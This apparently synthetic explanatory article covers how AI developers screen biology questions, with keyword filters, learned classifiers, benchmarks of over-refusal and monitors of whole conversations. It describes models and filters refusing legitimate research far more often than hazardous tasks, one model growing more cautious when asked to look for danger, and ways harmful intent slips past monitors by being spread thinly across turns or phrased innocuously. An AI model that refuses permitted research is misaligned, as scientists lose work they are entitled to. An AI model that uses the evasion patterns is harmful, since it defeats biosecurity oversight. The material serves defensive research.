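# Context-aware safeguards and keyword filters for sensitive biology questions in frontier language models

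## Why biology questions are hard to screen

Companies that run frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, screen users' biology questions because the same knowledge can be used to make a medicine or a weapon. The simplest screens check for particular words or check each message on its own. Newer ones also use the rest of the conversation, the account's history and whatever the company has verified about the user's institution. All of them block some people who have good reasons to ask and let through some requests that they should have stopped.

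### Dual-use knowledge

Knowledge is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and medical knowledge usually is. A live vaccine contains a weakened form of the microbe it protects against, so its makers have to grow that microbe. Captopril, a blood-pressure drug, came out of research on the venom of a Brazilian pit viper. The venom contains small protein fragments that block an enzyme involved in raising blood pressure, and chemists designed a pill that blocks the same enzyme. Researchers can't do this kind of work without discussing germs and toxins, so a filter that blocks words like "virus" or "venom" will also block many ordinary pharmacology questions.

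Over-blocking can hinder useful research. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, a biologist who works on biosecurity policy, names faster drug discovery and new cures for cancer and Alzheimer's among the hopes for AI in biology.

Developers can try to keep dangerous biology knowledge out of a model. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, classes such measures as "capability limitation" and gives reasons to doubt them. Developers can filter the training data, but material that would help someone misuse a pathogen overlaps with material that helps a vaccine designer, and a model may infer the missing information from harmless text anyway. They can also try to make a finished model unlearn a subject, but others may be able to reverse this with modest effort.

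So developers leave most of the biology in and try to control its use. The Forum sorts the remaining safeguards by function:

- behavioural alignment, which means training the model to decline harmful requests;
- detection and intervention, which covers filters on what goes in and comes out, and monitoring of accounts over time;
- access control, which settles who may use which capabilities;
- support for the wider ecosystem, for instance sharing information with the firms that make DNA to order and check what their customers want.

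The Forum also sorts safeguards by where they act: on the model's parameters, on the system around the model, or in the outside world. In July 2025 it found refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs in every member's safety framework. It listed context-aware access control as experimental or proposed. This safeguard reserves some capabilities for verified users, and OpenAI and Anthropic now run trusted access programmes of this kind.

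The Forum argues for using many safeguards at once because each is imperfect, so they should fail independently. Independence is hard to achieve, since two filters that check the same single message for the same cues will tend to make the same mistakes, and combining them adds little protection.

### What developers fear, and how they rate their models

The fear is that a model will help someone complete a project they would otherwise have failed at. Uplift is the usual word for how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The comparison matters because plenty of biology information is already on the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had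 Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

Anthropic concedes that producing a plan on paper is different from getting a result in a laboratory. Its 2024 laboratory pilot found no uplift, but it had only eight participants and used basic protocols, and the internet-only group did surprisingly well. Later laboratory trials with novices have not shown a significant overall gain either. The evidence for uplift is therefore much stronger for written plans than for laboratory work. Developers act on it because the worst outcome is so severe, and Anthropic classes the whole subject as low probability and high impact.

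Trained scientists are a concern as well as novices, so a user's scientific training does not establish why they are asking a question. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could, in the company's view, have supported weapons development.

OpenAI rates its models on a scale whose upper levels are High and Critical. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines High as the point where a model could meaningfully assist novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI rated all three models in its GPT-5.6 family High, and in November 2026 it gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating. The GPT-6.2 ratings appear in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with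 the models, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside tester SecureBio, describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from its predecessors in biology.

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic released its September 2026 model as Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair places the model at CB-1 but short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and its *System Card*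 (2026) for that model explains that several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 remained.

The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November, and Anthropic again decided against CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from the expert exercise behind the decision. Thirteen of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how novel its ideas were. thezvi agrees with the outcome but asks what result would have changed it. This is a fair complaint, because a threshold without a stated trigger is a matter of judgement. The level below CB-2 matters more for the everyday screening of questions, because safeguards are needed there.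 MCNAIR, in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds.

### The path of one request

Suppose a pharmacy student asks a chatbot how snake venom led to a blood-pressure pill. The provider can screen the question at up to five points, with different information available at each.

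The account check happens before any person or system reads the question. The provider may know the user's country, account type, any past flags and perhaps a verified identity or employer. For a student on an ordinary subscription, it may know very little. Identity checks require effort and reduce privacy, stolen documents can defeat them, and they may exclude people with legitimate reasons to stay anonymous, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

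The input screen comes next. It checks the student's message and, in some designs, the messages before it. It may be a list of words or a classifier, which is a program trained on examples to sort text into permitted and prohibited. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes OpenAI's version as a set of classifiers that block queries deemed potentially hazardous. An input screen can't check the model's answer, which is a serious gap because most of the danger in an exchange lies in what the model supplies. The same question can lead to a paragraph of history or a page of laboratory detail.

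The model itself receives the conversation, along with any instructions from the business that built the application. It can also answer a request in part. For dual-use requests from the general public, OpenAI trains its models to give high-level explanations and withhold the step-by-step detail a novice would need. But the model normally has only the text of the conversation to go on, so it can't verify that a user who mentions a pharmacy course is taking one.

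An output screen checks the question and the answer together. This makes the venom question easy to classify, since the answer is drug history. Anthropic runs classifiers on inputs and outputs in real time to block what it describes as a narrow class of harmful information. This screening adds some delay before the user gets a reply.

Later review can draw on the most information. Staff and automated systems can compare many conversations from one account over weeks and find a pattern that no single message would show. At OpenAI, a blocked response triggers an automated review, with human reviewers where necessary. The company may suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. By this stage, however, the user already has any answer that got past the earlier checks.

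A user who gets no answer may not be able to tell which of these points was responsible. A provider-side block comes from the provider's filter, while a model refusal is written by the model itself as a result of its training. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's system-level classifiers switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards did refuse, so a customer would not have noticed that the protection depended on the classifiers. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test, even without the classifiers.

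### Two errors and one threshold

A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard flags, and a miss is a harmful request that it does not flag. Developers sometimes define false positives more narrowly. In a passage on cybersecurity, Anthropic describes them as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". The two definitions can give very different counts of false positives. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the classifiers on Fable block most biology research tasks by design, and a weaker model, Opus 5, answers instead. If a vaccine researcher's legitimate request is blocked this way, it counts as a false positive under the first definition but not under the narrower one.

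Most learned classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold at which the system acts. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that score at or above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of harmful requests that score below it. Lowering the threshold can reduce misses but never false positives, and raising it can do the reverse. Reducing both therefore requires changing the classifier or the information it receives.

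Where to put *t* depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the expected cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false positive. Blocking is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If a miss did a million times as much harm as a false positive, blocking would be justified at any *p* above roughly one in a million, and the rule would turn away enormous numbers of innocent people. Nobody has a good estimate of *M*, since a single answer rarely decides whether an attack succeeds. But the inequality explains why a developer that takes the worst case seriously will tolerate many false alarms.

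Because harmful questions are rare, most of the questions a classifier flags can be legitimate even when its error rates are low. In a hypothetical set of one million biology questions, 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 9,999 legitimate questions, so about 99% of its flags would be wrong.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic says it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model both safely and quickly, and acknowledges that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers every protected subject, so it doesn't show much about how often a working biologist would trigger them.

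Better information changes a classifier's scores, which moving the threshold cannot do. Suppose a classifier that sees only the latest message gives a student's question about venom a risk score of 0.6 and another user's harmful request 0.5. Any threshold low enough to stop the harmful request also stops the student's question. But the student has spent the previous ten messages on the history of drugs, while the other user's earlier messages suggest harmful intent. If the classifier sees those messages and the scores become 0.1 and 0.8, any threshold between them gets both cases right. This works only if the extra information is reliable and the classifier weighs it well, and neither is guaranteed.

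Anthropic claims roughly this kind of improvement. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claims that biology blocks fell by about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in the company's early testing, and that the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop could have come from a better classifier or from a more permissive rule about what to block.

OpenAI has used information about the customer to decide which biology questions a model will answer. Its biology model of October 2026, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) as the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. The two differ in which requests they answer and who may use them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Organisations that want GPT-Rosalind-6 must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over access. On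 OpenAI's test of biological-risk knowledge, it refused 9.4% of questions, against 29.2% for Astra. It answered 78.3% correctly, against 63.3% for Astra, with refusals not counted as correct. The looser setting is not for everyone, since the test measures the kind of knowledge that OpenAI worries about.

OpenAI gives an approved laboratory more answers because it has learned facts about the laboratory that no single message could establish. Gathering such facts takes time, intrudes on privacy and favours people backed by an institution. It is still unclear which information beyond a single message improves the decision about whether to answer, and what drawbacks come with collecting it.

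## Filters that judge words and single messages

### How a keyword filter works

A keyword filter flags a text based on the listed words or patterns it contains. The crudest version flags a text on any single match. Others give each listed term a weight *w*. A term that occurs *n* times adds *w* × *n* to the text's score *S*, and the filter flags the text when *S* reaches a threshold *t*. The score does not depend on word order or the purpose of the question.

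A language model can do much of the work of drawing up a keyword list. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to keep dual-use biology out of a model's training data. They gave a language model about 15,000 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects, had it extract technical terms that rarely appear in general text, and then had it refine the list. The filter acted only on documents that contained at least two of the terms, which spares a text that uses one alarming word in passing. About 92% of the documents passed. In similar work on training data, Anthropic scored documents by the density of dangerous names, so that one mention in a long review article counts for less than one mention in a short note.

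A filter for users' messages has the same parts, and its results depend heavily on the length of its keyword list. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) tested three lists on 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts, using a filter that also matched similar spellings. They then ran each list over CORD-19, a large collection of research papers on coronaviruses, and counted the records it would remove.

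| List | Harmful prompts flagged (of 30) | Safe prompts flagged (of 30) | CORD-19 records removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, high-precision | 13 | 1 | 0.46% |
| Biosafety terms chosen by people | 18 | 2 | 20.87% |
| All terms combined | 22 | 13 | 70.40% |

The longest list caught four more harmful prompts than the middle list but flagged 11 more safe ones, and it still missed eight harmful prompts. The middle list looks like a good compromise, but the test included only 30 safe prompts, and two false positives out of 30 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 22%. The middle list would also have removed a fifth of the coronavirus literature in CORD-19, so a virologist would probably trigger it far more often than the prompt test suggests.

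### What a word list does well

Few checks on a text take less computing power than looking up words. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about O'Brien and colleagues' project, describes the computing power and delay as trivial compared with those of a learned model. Ordinary processors can run many lookups in parallel.

A keyword filter is also predictable. The same message always gets the same score, and anyone who has the list can work it out by hand. When a vaccine researcher complains about a block, the provider can find the word responsible, lower its weight and rerun old traffic to see what else changes. A learned classifier is much harder to audit this way.

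These strengths make a word list suitable for the first stage of a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes such a system in its public chat service. After each round of conversation, the service compares the user's query with a keyword list. If a term matches, a second model reviews the question and answer against written safety standards, and the system decides whether to withdraw the exchange. DeepSeek tested this on 1,120 of its own questions, covering many kinds of harm. It reported that unsafe answers fell from 25.2% to 8.5% and refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. By subtraction, the share of answers that were safe and still informative fell from about 69% to 64%, so the system also removed some acceptable answers.

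O'Brien and colleagues also built a cascade, with a small trained classifier behind their word list. For the last stage of training, the list alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, clearing nearly half of the documents the list had flagged, and a less cautious threshold reduced it to 2.02%. A second filter like this can correct a list's false positives but not its misses, because a text with too few listed terms never reaches it.

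### Why a learned classifier can behave like a word list

To build a learned single-message classifier, developers label a collection of messages as harmful or safe, then train a model until its scores agree with the labels. The classifier uses no keyword list. It processes the whole message, so it can learn that "toxin" near "neutralise" usually means something different from "toxin" elsewhere.

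Training only pushes the classifier towards the right labels. If a few words are enough to get most labels right, the classifier may learn those words and little else. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for it in guard models, the classifiers that developers place around a chatbot. They began with the training data of one called WildGuard and measured how strongly each word *w* goes with a label *y*:

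LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) × log( *p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*) ).

The fraction compares how common the label is among texts containing the word with how common it is overall. The factor in front keeps very rare words from dominating. Many of the harmful examples were commands, so words such as "write" and "create" became associated with the harmful label. The paper's examples of safe prompts that might be wrongly flagged include a request to create a social media campaign about obesity.

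The team then combined random samples of the 100 words most strongly tied to the harmful label into meaningless strings, which a classifier that responded to meaning should have passed. WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these strings as the number of such words grew, but this did not happen with strings of random words.

Correcting for word cues can make a filter miss more harmful messages. Tasawong and colleagues scored each message a second time with its words shuffled, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracted part of that score from the original. At full strength, the correction for harmful-sounding words raised WildGuard's precision, the share of flagged messages that were harmful, from 69.2% to 75.0%. It also lowered recall, the share of harmful messages caught, from 93.6% to 86.3%, because some of the correct catches had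 depended on the vocabulary too.

Two other papers reported similar results. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) revealed prompts to guard models a tenth at a time, from left to right. Many guards' scores jumped when a suspicious-looking fragment appeared, while the scores of a guard with a different design changed more smoothly. *The Illusion of Intent* examined linear probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal activations instead of its text. Some developers hope that activations reveal more about the user's intent than words do. The probes scored 1.0 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their score fell below 0.10 once the researchers removed the most telling words. A score that far below chance means that the remaining cues usually led the probes to the wrong answer.

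Filters may be able to avoid flagging prompts just because they contain alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a guard with a false-positive rate of 4% on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary. But this guard was trained on WildGuard's training data, and Tasawong and colleagues found that the vocabulary of XSTest's safe prompts closely resembles that of the safe examples in that data. WildGuard itself had a precision of 98.4% on XSTest but only 39.9% on another benchmark of borderline prompts. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because precision depends on the mix of prompts, but the 4% may still be partly due to familiar wording. The 4% was also measured on general prompts, and working biologists use alarming vocabulary much more densely.

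### An antivenom question and an attached file

Suppose a filter gives "toxin" 3 points and "venom" 2, and blocks messages that score 4 or more. A student asks, "How does an antivenom neutralise the main toxin in cobra venom?" The question scores 5, so the filter blocks it, although the answer is about treating snakebite. Another user writes, "Please check the attached file and suggest improvements." This message contains no listed word, so it scores 0 whether the file holds a bread recipe or the sequence of a protein.

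A better classifier could fix the antivenom error, because the message contains the words "antivenom" and "neutralise", which the keyword filter doesn't use. No classifier can judge the request about the file from its wording alone, because the wording is the same whatever the file contains. The same limit applies when a message's meaning depends on earlier ones.

This is a practical problem in biology because researchers routinely work with sequences, protein structures and tables of measurements. A filter that receives such a file still has to interpret it, and Wang, Xu and colleagues write in *BioSecBench-Function* that working out biological function from experimental data is slow and depends on experts.

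### BioSecBench-Refusal

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) turned this contrast into a benchmark of 107 tasks written by fourteen subject experts. The 61 Routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming vocabulary. One is a request for short proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on new antivenoms. The 46 Red-Team tasks are fictional requests in plain technical language, with a hazard in the attached data that becomes clear only through analysis.

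The team tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 16 pairings of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model open files and run tools. Each pair attempted every task three times, for 5,136 runs, of which 4,627 gave a verdict the team could score.

Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both. Nearly every pair refused a larger share of the legitimate tasks than of the hazardous ones, and the gap grew as the biosafety level of the work rose from 1 to 3. (There were too few tasks at level 4 to compare.)

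Most refusals were blocks by the provider's filter. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. The filter stopped the blocked requests before the model could respond, so these figures don't show how GPT-5.5 would have handled them.

In a second version of the test, the agents had to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. Scoring was stricter in the second version because an agent also had to give a reason that matched one from a human reviewer. Wintermute and colleagues take the result as a sign that reasoning about the data can uncover hazards that filters miss, but they call it preliminary because provider-side blocks left few requests for the models to judge.

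The Routine tasks make the result less encouraging. When GPT-5.5 had to judge them in one harness, the model itself refused 20%, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. It had refused only 4% when it just had to do the work. The instruction to look for danger seems to have made the model more cautious about all tasks, and the increase in refusals of legitimate work was larger than the gain in hazards caught.

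Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal agent would accept every Routine task, but they argue that refusing one applies a stricter standard than the journals that published the methods did. They also argue that the right refusal rate depends on who is using the system, so an open consumer chatbot and a platform for verified scientists could have different rates. They point out that misuse would take many exchanges and laboratory work, and that companies screen DNA orders, so someone who got help with a task the model should have refused would still have much more to do to make a weapon.

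The authors have an interest in the result. Several work for LatchBio, which sells biology software, and others for American Wetware. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle, calling his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "one of frustration". Their interest is a reason to check their explanation of the measurements, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

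### Does the wording cause the refusals?

Across the 16 pairs, refusal rates on Routine and Red-Team tasks had a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the surface text of the request alone triggers both kinds of refusal. They may well be right, but the correlation can't establish it.

Differences in general strictness would produce the same pattern. If one provider blocks nearly all virology as policy and another blocks almost nothing, the first will refuse many tasks of both kinds and the second will refuse few of either. The two refusal rates will then correlate strongly across providers, even if the strict provider's classifier identifies the subject perfectly. The correlation mostly reflects how strict each provider is, so it doesn't show which features of a request led to a refusal.

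The 16 pairs are also not all independent. Eight use Anthropic models, and six of the ten models appear twice, once in each of two harnesses. If a provider runs similar filters over several of its models, those results will cluster, and a few well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation on their own.

The finding that legitimate tasks drew more refusals than hazardous ones is better evidence. A system that recognised the hazards in the data should have refused the hazardous tasks more often. But the benchmark's design partly explains this result, because the Routine tasks generally contain many words that might trigger a filter, while the Red-Team tasks avoid the obvious ones. The result shows that the safeguards often failed to find hazards in the attached data. It doesn't show whether they responded to single words or to the topic as a whole, which a provider may block as a matter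 of policy.

The benchmark has no controls that change one thing at a time to test directly whether surface text triggers refusals. Researchers could reword the antivenom task without the word "toxin" and leave the science unchanged, or keep the wording and swap the attached file for a harmless one. If refusals changed with the wording but not with the file, that would be strong evidence that they depend on surface text.

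Some evidence suggests that filters don't rely on simple word matching. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that overcautious models seldom refused plainly benign biology. Their wrong refusals clustered on questions closely related to dangerous knowledge, which SecureBio attributes to misjudging borderline cases rather than to blanket refusal. A simple word list would wrongly flag more of the plainly benign questions, since even one about hand-washing can contain "pathogen". Both results most likely mean that current filters respond to a request's apparent topic, which they detect largely from its vocabulary.

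### Giving the data to a classifier

A provider-side block doesn't show which part of the system caused it, so LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tests input classifiers separately, using guard models that anyone can download. LatchBio took 33 red-team and 40 routine tasks from the benchmark and pasted the data files into the text that each guard received. This gave the classifier the information that was missing from the request about the attached file.

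LatchBio tested six guards, ran each three times on every task and took the majority verdict. Two of them, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, accept a written policy, and LatchBio gave them one about biological weapons. The other four used their own categories.

Llama Guard 4 came out best. It flagged 76% of the red-team tasks, but it also refused 22 of the 40 routine ones, and its overall score was 58%. That is barely better than no filter at all, since a guard that accepted everything would get the 40 routine tasks right and score 55%. Nemotron accepted 88% of routine tasks and caught 9% of threats. (LatchBio puts its overall score at roughly 28%, which can't be right, because those two rates work out at about 52%.)

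Shieldstral, a new classifier from the French company Mistral, ranked the tasks in the wrong order, with an average risk score of 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for red-team tasks. If one task of each kind is drawn at random, Shieldstral gives the red-team task the higher score only about 41% of the time, and changing the threshold would not correct this ranking.

The routine tasks that most guards refused all involved a well-known disease or hazard. Four of the six guards refused a task about a diagnostic test for Ebola, and five refused one about controlling malaria through mosquitoes. LatchBio suspects that the guards associate such names with outbreaks. This fits the evidence on shortcut learning, but LatchBio didn't test the idea by changing the names.

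Even when Llama Guard 4 caught a real threat, it may not have recognised the biological hazard. It applied its biological weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to real threats. It filed the threats it caught under abuse of a code interpreter, a category about misusing software tools. LatchBio attributes this to the guard reacting to the presence of a script or a sequence file. If so, its 76% score is very little evidence that it can recognise a biological hazard, and a harmless file of the same type might also set it off.

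Long genetic sequences also sometimes caused WildGuard to give no verdict and instead repeat a phrase or print invented sequence. gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning, stayed on the subject and usually raised the question of dual use, but its reasoning still led to a harmless interpretation in 84% of its red-team runs. In one case it asserted that a piece of genetic engineering was normal crop improvement, without doing the analysis that would have shown otherwise.

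Extra information is therefore of little use to a classifier that can't interpret it. LatchBio gives no scores for the same guards without the files, so how much the files helped or hurt is unknown. Developers had trained most of these guards for other fields, and none could run the tools a biologist would use on a sequence. The test covers only one layer, input classifiers, and LatchBio says it doesn't assess the large providers' complete systems. The caveat about the company's commercial interest applies here too.

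A general-purpose model that can open the files and analyse them may do better. LatchBio later ran the full benchmark on an updated version of xAI's Grok 4.6, the only model in its tests to score above 50% both for refusing red-team tasks and for completing routine ones. Nearly all its refusals came from the model rather than a filter. It helped with work on neutralising toxins but declined requests to redesign them. This suggests that a model can be strict about hazards while limiting research less than the earlier 16 pairs suggested. But a score above 50% can still leave many hazards undetected, and LatchBio does not publish the exact rates.

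## Why a conversation cannot be judged message by message

LatchBio at least gave its guards the data files that contained the hazard. A single-message filter never receives the earlier messages or the model's answers, and sometimes a conversation is harmful only as a whole.

### What a single score leaves out

Call the user's messages *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ and the model's answers *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ. A single-message filter computes a risk score *s*(*m*ᵢ) for each message and blocks when

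*s*(*m*ᵢ) ≥ *t*,

where *t* is the threshold. Whether the conversation is harmful depends on all of it:

*H*(*m*₁, *a*₁, *m*₂, *a*₂, …, *m*ₙ, *a*ₙ).

*H* should include the model's answers because the same questions do little harm if the model declines all of them. *DeepContext* (2026), which describes a monitor with a running memory of the conversation, notes that judging only the current turn assumes that turn contains enough information to make the judgment.

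A toy example shows how badly scoring messages separately can fail. Suppose every conversation has two messages, each independently equally likely to be type A or type B, and is harmful exactly when the types match. Whichever type a message is, its conversation has a 50% chance of being harmful, so the most accurate score for any single message is 0.5. Adding or averaging the scores doesn't help, because they are all the same. Anyone who reads both messages can classify every conversation correctly.

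Real messages usually reveal more about intent than the formal argument assumes. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a biology classifier with no memory on 90 harmful four-turn conversations, each written to spread the intent across the turns. The classifier had flagged 51.1% of them by the first turn and 97.8% by the third. The paper adds that harm spread thinly enough to stay below the threshold in every message could still get past, and it leaves monitoring of whole conversations to future work. So the formal argument proves that some harmful conversations can escape a single-message filter, but it doesn't show how common they are.

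### Three causes

Later messages refer back to earlier ones. "And at what temperature?" is about baking if the previous message was about bread dough, and about storage if it was about a flu vaccine. A filter given only those four words must score both questions the same.

A user's purpose can also become clear over several messages. Someone might ask about the life cycle of mosquitoes, then the price of bed nets, then the month when the rains start in a particular district. No single question shows that they plan to prevent malaria, but the three together leave little doubt. A harmful purpose can become clear in the same way.

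Finally, a set of requests can together achieve a harmful goal even though none of them does so alone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines this case formally. Each answer may be ordinary textbook material. The uplift comes from having a knowledgeable helper supply all the pieces, and it can occur even if the user never reveals a purpose.

Each of these causes requires a monitor to retain different information. It may need only the previous message to interpret a question about temperature, but it needs most of what the user has written to work out their purpose. It needs the model's answers to judge what they provide in combination, possibly over many messages and sometimes across separate conversations.

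### How context clears people

Suppose a researcher spends an hour discussing an inactivated vaccine, which contains killed virus, and then asks, "How can we tell whether any of the virus is still alive?" Read alone, the question could come from someone who wants live virus. The earlier messages show that she is planning a safety check, because any live virus left in the vaccine could infect the people who receive it.

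If a filter blocks whenever a single message scores high, reassuring context can't offset one alarming message, because the highest score in a conversation never falls as more messages are added.

Long conversations also give such a filter more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 40 messages has a 33% chance of at least one false positive. Real errors tend to cluster by topic, so most users may never see one while a virologist sees several.

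### Why adding up the scores fails

Adding up the scores of individual messages can catch a worrying conversation that a single-message filter misses, but it also flags harmless conversations if they are long enough. With a threshold of 0.5, a single-message filter misses a worrying conversation whose four messages score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, because no message reaches the threshold. A running sum reaches 0.5 at the third message and ends at 0.8. But the sum also flags a conversation of twenty trivial messages scoring 0.05 each, because they add up to 1.0.

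Averaging removes the effect of length but brings back the original problem. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves this for weighted averages. If every message scores *s* and message *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, the average is

(*w*₁*s* + … + *w*ₙ*s*) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) = *s*,

however many messages there are. More generally, an average can't exceed the highest score in it, so it never reaches a threshold that every message stays below.

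Corll draws an analogy with CUSUM, a method for detecting a lasting shift in a stream of measurements. It subtracts a fixed allowance *k* from each new score and never lets the total fall below zero:

*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *s*(*m*ᵢ) − *k*).

With *k* = 0.05, this handles both conversations above correctly. It fails on a third, in which a microbiology student sends twenty harmless messages that each score 0.1 because of their vocabulary.

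| Rule, with a threshold of 0.5 | Worrying conversation (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) | Twenty trivial messages (0.05 each) | Microbiology student (twenty at 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.3, passes | 0.05, passes | 0.1, passes |
| Average | 0.2, passes | 0.05, passes | 0.1, passes |
| Running sum | 0.8, flagged | 1.0, flagged | 2.0, flagged |
| CUSUM with *k* = 0.05 | 0.6, flagged | 0, passes | 1.0, flagged |

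Corll's own formula starts from the highest score of any single message and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match any suspicious pattern, with extra points for signs such as steadily rising scores. Because it uses a share, a conversation's length alone doesn't raise its score. On 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless chats. It also cleared all 60 mostly harmless chats that contained one suspicious turn.

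That test concerned attempts to override a model's instructions, which often contain telltale phrases. In two other collections, the harmful conversations used innocuous wording, so the formula had no scores to combine and caught none of them. Biology could also cause the opposite problem. If nearly every message from a specialist matches some pattern, the share of matching messages is close to 1 whether the specialist is harmless or harmful.

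More elaborate formulas for combining message scores would have the same limit. They use only the scores, not the content of the messages, so two conversations with the same scores in the same order get the same verdict, whatever they are about. To tell such conversations apart, a monitor has to read each one as a whole.

### What reading the whole conversation adds

Developers already run exchange classifiers, which assess the model's output together with the conversation that led to it. Academic studies of similar monitors give a rough idea of how much the extra context helps.

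Pramod and colleagues built 1,165 conversations between a user and an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email. In 582 of them, a harmful goal was spread over three to thirteen requests. One monitor was given only the agent's current message and rated the action in it. Another rated the same action but was also given the conversation up to that point. With false positives held to at most 10%, the first caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations and the second 94.3%. Adding the earlier conversation eliminated about three-quarters of the misses, but the simpler monitor still did well, which fits the result in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*.

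The monitors were much worse at identifying when a conversation became harmful. Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as well timed if it fell between the assistant's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. Monitors that rated the assistant's actions produced a well-timed first flag in only 33% to 50% of harmful conversations. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag on a harmful conversation counts as a success in most tests, but a monitor that flags preparation could also flag a student who never goes any further.

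The monitors also gave too little weight to the assistant's answers. In another test, the assistant refused instead of taking its first harmful step. Most monitors that rated actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, although the user had received no harmful help. The exact rates may not carry over to biology, because the conversations covered general misuse and were all synthetic, with one model writing both the assistant's messages and the tools' output.

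A monitor can advise the assistant as well as flag problems. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, trained a monitor called TrajSafe that follows the conversation and can give the assistant private advice before each reply. It can let the message pass, suggest asking about the user's purpose, limit what the answer contains, steer towards a safer goal or tell the assistant to refuse. Training rewarded it for safe outcomes and penalised it for interfering with harmless conversations.

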